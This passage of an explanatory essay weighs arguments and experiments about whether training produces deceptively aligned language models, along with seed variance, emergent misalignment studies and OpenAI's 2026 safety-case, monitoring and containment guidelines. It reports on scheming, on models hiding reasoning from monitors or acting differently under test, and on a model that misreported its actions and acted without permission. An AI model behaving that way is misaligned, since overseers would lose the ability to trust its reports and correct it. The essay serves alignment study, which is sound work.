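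*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) restates the argument with the condition that there is no strong reason to expect the less common outcome. Belrose and Pope think the success of deep learning is such a reason. One commenter mentions a follow-up to the CoinRun experiment in which the agent learned to seek the coin when it was moved in only a couple of percent of training episodes. Many stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned the intended one.

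Another commenter says this may not carry over to deception, because the CoinRun agent could not plan to mislead anyone. An agent with the wrong goal therefore scored worse once the coin moved, whereas a capable deceptive model would score well wherever the coin was. Unusual training examples can correct a wrong goal only if the model acts on that goal during training.

Belrose and Pope also question whether a network's goal is a separate part that causes its behaviour. They regard a goal as a description of a pattern in behaviour, and they argue that training a network as a whole usually works better than building it from reusable parts. If they are right, there is no separate goal to measure or replace, so Hubinger's comparison of lengths has no basis.

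They then give two reasons why the biases of neural networks should discourage deception. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of if-then reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a deceptive model has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. The experiments on transformers and strings of bits support this general tendency.

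But a model that rarely misbehaves can have low average sensitivity. Suppose a model misbehaves only when ten separate signs are all present, and each input is a string of ten bits recording which signs are present. Flipping any of the ten bits changes the output for the string of all ones, and flipping the only zero changes it for each of the ten strings with a single zero. Across all 1,024 strings, the average sensitivity is (10 + 10)/1,024, or about 0.02, compared with 1 for the function that returns the first bit. A preference for low sensitivity therefore only slightly favours a model that never misbehaves, which has a sensitivity of 0, over this one. It more strongly disfavours models that change their behaviour often.

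Besides, the network may not need to learn the sudden change separately. In Hubinger's account, the change follows from planning, which the model also needs for its ordinary work. The argument about shallow networks has a similar gap, because a model can get around the limit of a single pass by writing out its reasoning.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that future systems will start scheming spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Hubinger considers deception the default outcome of training. Carlsmith finds none of the arguments about the finished model's properties very forceful, and thinks a loose version of the counting argument is mainly a reason not to dismiss the possibility of scheming.

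### Which premises have experimental support

Experiments on trained networks bear on several premises of these arguments, though usually through something easier to measure than a goal.

| Premise | Evidence from trained networks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The path of training affects the result | Random seeds and starting weights changed behaviour on unfamiliar data, at least under some settings | Whether goals vary in the same way |
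| Training favours simplicity | Image networks preferred colour to shape, and transformers preferred functions of low sensitivity | Whether the same bias favours goals with short descriptions |
| Training avoids most of the solutions that fit | Networks learned addition from few examples, and SGD avoided nearby bad solutions | Whether it also avoids solutions that behave well on every test |
| Penalising computation reduces capability | The smallest translation models that fitted their data generalised worst | What happens if the developer penalises running time instead of size |

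The premises specific to deception have weaker support. Hubinger derives the shorter goal by imagining the model divided into three parts, and Carlsmith assumes the ten extra steps. The claim that a small change can turn a short-term goal into a long-term one also rests on reasoning about what gradient descent would do. ARC's counterexamples concern imagined predictors and reporters.

This makes μ very hard to set. A developer could raise it until performance began to fall and then stop just short. In the invented example where failures carry a 70-bit penalty, performance stays the same up to μ = 1.33, and by then the aligned model has replaced the deceptive one. Where failures carry a 40-bit penalty, performance falls at μ = 0.6, and the model just before that point is deceptive. In both cases the developer would see a capable model that behaves well in training.

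## Checking the result and deciding how far to rely on it

Good behaviour in training doesn't show that a penalty has worked, so the developer has to test the model in ways that could reveal a failure. A reasonable procedure for a penalty used in fine-tuning has five steps.

1. Train with several penalty strengths, including zero. If the unwanted behaviour falls steadily as the strength rises, the penalty is probably causing the fall.
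2. Repeat each setting with different random seeds. This shows how much the result varies when the developer changes nothing on purpose.
3. Measure the loss on the task that the model is supposed to learn. A model that has learned nothing won't have learned the wrong thing either.
4. Test the model on inputs where the wanted and unwanted solutions give different answers. Ordinary held-out data may contain none.
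5. Remove the penalty and continue training. This shows whether the unwanted behaviour comes back.

The two-weight model shows why the developer needs all of these steps. Suppose the weights start at zero and training minimises the squared error on the example (1, 2) with target 5, plus λ(|w₁| + |w₂|). The unwanted behaviour is any response to the bare order, (1, 0).

| λ | Prediction on (1, 2) | Prediction on (1, 0) | Prediction on (1, 0) after further training without the penalty |
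|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4.975 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 4.75 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model passes the test on (1, 0) at every positive penalty strength, even at λ = 20, where its prediction on the training example shows that it has learned nothing. When the developer removes the penalty, gradient descent moves the weights along (1, 2) until they fit the example again. The prediction on (1, 0) then rises to λ/20, which at λ = 20 restores the full default preference. The effect of the weakest penalty lasts best here because it leaves the least error for later training to correct.

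Repeating the runs from other starting weights would change the results only at λ = 0, because for each positive λ, training eventually reaches the same weights from any start.

Language models have failed several of these tests. A KL penalty stopped a model from learning altered arithmetic. Misalignment returned after researchers removed a KL penalty, and it also returned while a penalty on internal features was still on. The developer should therefore also try training for longer with the penalty on.

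### How much the seed alone changes

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares repeating a run with a new seed to measuring the same object twice to check a ruler's precision. Its researchers had been comparing fine-tuning recipes as if each recipe always gave the same score. When they changed only the seed, the variation between runs was roughly twice the error of ±3.4 percentage points from testing on just 1,000 questions. Adding more questions would reduce that error but not the variation between runs.

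*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested language models on standard language-understanding tasks with five seeds each. The variance in accuracy across seeds was 18.22 on one task (a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points) and over 12 on two others. No seed was consistently the best, not even 42, which some researchers consider lucky.

If results vary between seeds with standard deviation s, and the developer trains n models with the penalty and n without it, then

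standard error of the difference between the averages = s × √(2/n)

With s = 4.3, this is 6.1 points for one run of each kind and 1.9 points for ten of each. An improvement of 5 points is therefore weak evidence with single runs but fairly convincing with ten.

The developer may need fewer runs if each comparison uses the same seed with and without the penalty. Suppose three seeds lead to 20%, 30% and 40% misaligned answers without the penalty, and 14%, 25% and 33% with it. The averages, 30% and 24%, differ by less than the results from different seeds do. But the penalty lowered the rate by 5 to 7 points with every seed, which is much better evidence that it works than the averages alone.

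*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) similarly gives each seed its own baseline in the statistical analysis, because the starting weights substantially affected how well the networks handled out-of-distribution inputs. The timing of the measurement also mattered, because the property under study was related to generalisation earlier in training, but someone who looked only at the end could easily have concluded that the two were unrelated.

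A developer should also check what the seed controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed changed the starting weights but not the order of the data, so the reported spread is only a lower bound on the variation between runs. The full variation may not be much larger. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the two separately and together in language models of 300 million weights, with five runs for each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did, so either source of randomness alone produced most of the variation.

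Those differences in loss are tiny, but models with similar losses can make different predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between the predictions of models that differed only in their seed. Early in training the models quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more reliably on common words than on rare ones, so a test on ordinary text could understate how much two runs differ in unusual situations.

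Researchers can now study how results vary between seeds without training the models themselves. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new pre-training runs, nine at each of five model sizes, which makes ten models of each size when the original runs are included. However, the largest has only 410 million weights, and the spread in benchmark scores or word predictions is a poor guide to the spread in harmful behaviour, so a developer who wants to reduce misaligned answers has to measure how much the rate of those answers varies.

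### A recovery that depended on answer length

Repeating runs does not help if the result comes from some other difference between the two conditions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found such a problem in *An Emergent Mirage*, when they tested whether a model can recover from emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained it on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and also tried starting and ending with the safe answers. During training they repeatedly asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers.

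The first round of risky training sharply increased the rate of misaligned answers. About 40 safe examples then brought it down again, and a second round of risky training did not bring the misalignment back. A company could have taken this for an easy and lasting repair.

However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the two sets similar in length, the second round of risky training did make the model misaligned again. They conclude that the difference in length largely explained the apparently rapid realignment. The model still realigned to some extent when the lengths were similar.

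The study doesn't establish how length had this effect. Longer answers may provide more training. If safe answers averaged 300 tokens and risky ones 100, 40 safe examples would contain as many tokens as 120 risky ones.

Answer length can distort the test as well as the training. Suppose that, in each of two models, 40% of short answers and 10% of long answers are misaligned. If the first model gives short answers 80% of the time, its overall rate of misalignment is 34%. If the second gives them 20% of the time, its rate is 16%. A penalty that only made answers longer could therefore appear to have more than halved misalignment. The developer can check for this by comparing answers of similar length, and can avoid it in training by matching the datasets for length and format.

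Rao and colleagues also tried StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, and found no strong sign of the misalignment. Emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to harmless questions, so a company that relied on StrongREJECT could have approved a misaligned model. A sharp turn in the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights was no more reliable as a warning sign. Earlier research had found such a turn at about the time misalignment appeared, but in the new experiments these turns occurred throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

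This study also falls short of the five-step procedure, because it fine-tuned only one model, concentrated on financial advice and reports no repeated seeds. It provides better evidence that length can mislead an experimenter than it does about emergent misalignment in general. Rao and colleagues reproduced the original effect and claim only that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust it is.

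### What a penalty can measure

Even a well-tested penalty acts on something a computer can calculate, such as the size of the weights, the running time or the distance from another model. Nobody can calculate whether a model has good intentions, so the developer needs an argument linking the calculated quantity to those intentions, and that argument may hold in the tested cases but fail elsewhere. In the two-weight model, the absolute penalty stopped favouring the user's benefit once authority was measured on a finer scale. Penalising distance from a reference model helps only where the reference model behaves well, and penalising running time may make a model less capable before it makes the model more honest.

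Quintin Pope, who co-wrote *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, describes the same difficulty in a review of research on the biases of gradient descent. One of the main tools in this research is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output on another:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output for x changes with each weight. In the two-weight model, K is 5 between (1, 2) and itself, and 1 between (1, 2) and (1, 0). Training that raises the prediction on (1, 2) by 5 therefore raises the prediction on (1, 0) by 1, which is the default preference that the first trial found.

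Researchers can use a large network's kernel to rank functions by how easily the network learns them, and can then sort these functions by frequency, from smooth to jagged. But Pope points out that it is much harder to work out which functions would make a network fond of geese, let alone make it deceive people or seek power. He suggests studying the kernels of language models after pre-training, because meaningful behaviours may have become easier to learn by then. He had found no papers that attempted this.

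### Choosing data or choosing settings

A developer who can't express the desired behaviour as a penalty may still be able to give examples of it. *You Are What You Eat* argues that most current alignment methods, including RLHF, work this way because they change the data the model learns from. Its argument rests partly on singular learning theory, a statistical theory that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, where many different weight settings can perform equally well.

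The theory gives an approximate score for each solution when the number of training examples, n, is large:

score = n × loss + c × log n

Here the loss is the average per example, and c is the local learning coefficient. This measures a solution's complexity, and it is lower when the loss stays low over a broader region around the solution. In the Bayesian posterior, the solution with the lower score is more probable. A simple but less accurate solution therefore beats an accurate but complex one as long as

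n / log n < (difference in c) / (difference in loss)

As an invented example, suppose a simple solution and an accurate one have the same loss on most training examples, but the simple solution's loss is 1 higher on examples where they conflict. Suppose also that the accurate solution's c is 10 higher.

| Share of examples where the solutions conflict | Difference in average loss | Examples needed before the accurate solution wins | Conflicting examples among these |
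|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | About 650 | 65 |
| 1% | 0.01 | About 9,100 | 91 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | About 117,000 | 117 |
| 0% | 0 | It never wins | 0 |

Even if the data specify the right behaviour exactly, training can produce a simpler, wrong behaviour if too few examples distinguish the two. The paper gives this as a reason for concern about human values, which have many exceptions that a simpler rule could leave out.

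The developer could also change the settings. A change that halved the difference in complexity would reduce the number of examples needed in the second row from 9,100 to about 4,200. Raising the share of conflicting examples to 10% would reduce it to 650. With these numbers, changing the data makes more difference than changing the settings. In the last row, however, no amount of data helps, and only a change in the relative complexity of the solutions can. Deceptive alignment belongs in that row if the deceptive model behaves perfectly throughout training.

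The formula describes Bayesian learning, but gradient descent does not necessarily find the most probable solution. The paper cites one experiment in which training followed a similar course. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt, and the models first approached a simpler solution, then moved to a more complex one. In that experiment the simpler solution generalised and the complex one memorised, so the theory does not imply that simpler solutions are always worse.

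Developers often compress a trained model by removing weights or storing them less precisely, so that it can run on a phone or other small device. *You Are What You Eat* warns that this tends to sacrifice performance for lower complexity and could make the problem worse. The developer should therefore test the compressed version as well as the original.

Pope gives another reason to concentrate on data. In experiments he reviews, a network's neural tangent kernel changed during training to match the labels, which suggests that networks learn some of their inductive bias from the data. He compares this with people, who recognise animals mainly by shape but liquids by texture. A bias that depends on the kind of object would be almost impossible to build into an architecture, so he thinks a network would have to learn it.

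Pope leaves open whether enough data can remove the differences between architectures, but one experiment he discusses suggests that data alone may not be enough. The networks learned a simple feature that classified most of the training examples correctly, then memorised the rest, although a slightly more complex feature would have classified every example correctly. Pope reports that he continued training to 2.5 million steps with weight decay, and the networks still did not switch to the more complex feature.

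Memorisation had undermined training on Waterbirds in the same way, but with coloured borders the share of exceptions mattered much more than weight decay. A sensible approach is to start with examples that separate the two solutions, then use penalties to stop the network from memorising them. If nobody can write such examples, the developer has to rely more on the settings.

*You Are What You Eat* uses the history of the steam engine to answer the objection that developers don't need a theory of what gradient descent learns because trial and error has worked so far. Engineers built early engines without a theory of heat, but as pressures and temperatures rose, accidents killed people and thermodynamics became necessary for safety. The comparison is a good reason to develop the theory, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide now how far to rely on a model. Testing is still the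 best evidence available for that decision, though it covers only the situations somebody thought to test.

### From small models to frontier training

Most experiments on training settings use models much smaller than the ones AI companies deploy, and results can change with size. For instance, inoculation prompting prevented emergent misalignment much better in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights than in one with 7 billion. Fehlauer and colleagues found that even the variation between random seeds depends on size, so a developer can't assume that a small model's margin of error applies to a large one.

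Testing a penalty on models of several sizes can show whether its effect weakens as models grow. If it prevents 90% of misaligned answers at 1 billion weights, 70% at 8 billion and 40% at 64 billion, the developer should not expect it to do much at 500 billion. A stable effect would be more encouraging, but a larger model may gain abilities that change the problem, such as recognising when it is being tested.

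Reinforcement learning makes it harder to predict a more capable model's behaviour from a small model's, because the model's own actions determine much of its later training data, as *You Are What You Eat* points out. If a small model never finds a way to cheat on a task, it is never rewarded for cheating, but a more capable model trained with the same settings may find one and learn to use it.

Developers still have to rely partly on small runs, because otherwise they would begin the large run without evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller training runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Such evidence can justify moving to the next stage, but the developer has to repeat the tests there.

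Even a model's immediate successor can behave differently. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newer model was less honest with users about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, which suggests it expects different training to produce better behaviour.

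### Combining a training bias with other safeguards

An imperfect bias can still be useful. Suppose 10% of training runs would produce a dangerous model, and a monitoring system would miss 20% of those models. The chance of an undetected dangerous model is then 2%. If a penalty prevents half of the dangerous models and the monitor still misses 20% of the rest, the chance falls to 1%.

The benefit depends on which models the penalty prevents. If it prevents only models that the monitor would have caught, the chance stays at 2%. If it also makes the remaining ones harder to detect, so that the monitor misses half of them, the chance rises to 2.5%. A penalty on long written reasoning could make them harder to detect by teaching the model to reason in a single pass. The developer should therefore test the penalty and the monitor together.

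A developer can combine this evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them.

Test results can support only a limited claim. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 400 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate on similar inputs is below about 0.75%. For a model that handles a million requests a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean about 7,500 misaligned answers a day. The limit doesn't apply to inputs unlike the trials, or to a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

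OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI aspires to documentation that amounts to a safety case, but acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

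OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For alignment training, OpenAI asks developers to avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks. AI agents and people should check the training data, and developers should adjust the automated graders to penalise cheating. Developers should also track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that stop a run. The graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, because training could then teach the model to hide its thoughts from monitors.

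Containment requires secure test environments, and developers should repeatedly attack these environments using versions of the model from the training run. OpenAI also recommends storing records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The monitoring system should detect harmful actions as they happen, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before it does damage. In August, OpenAI had already extended monitoring to all reinforcement-learning training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. Help Net Security reports that the system adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors.

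The guidelines also call for written dissents before a run and approval by senior leaders, and they require developers to be able to return to an earlier version of the model. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. The alignment measures in these accounts act on data, rewards and grading, and none involves choosing an optimiser, an architecture or a weight penalty for its inductive bias. A developer could still cite such a choice in the argument as a reason to think a harmful solution is less likely, supported by tests like those above.

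OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company now uses safety cases. During training, OpenAI depends more on containment and monitoring because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. After deployment, models have wider access to the outside world, so alignment and other controls matter more. OpenAI therefore relies more on a model's learned behaviour just as the model starts to receive a much wider range of inputs.

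Thezvi welcomes the September guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also like companies to treat a model's attempt to cause harm as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. This would help judge a training bias, since a blocked attempt is still evidence that training produced the wrong behaviour.

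Outside researchers have begun to check some of these claims. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026. Thezvi thinks the organisations get less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months assessing whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions. It will examine training data, records of changes to training and model versions saved during training.

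One of the claims Apollo will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. Even if that is true, a model could still subvert them, because it can learn a harmful solution that training never specifically rewarded.
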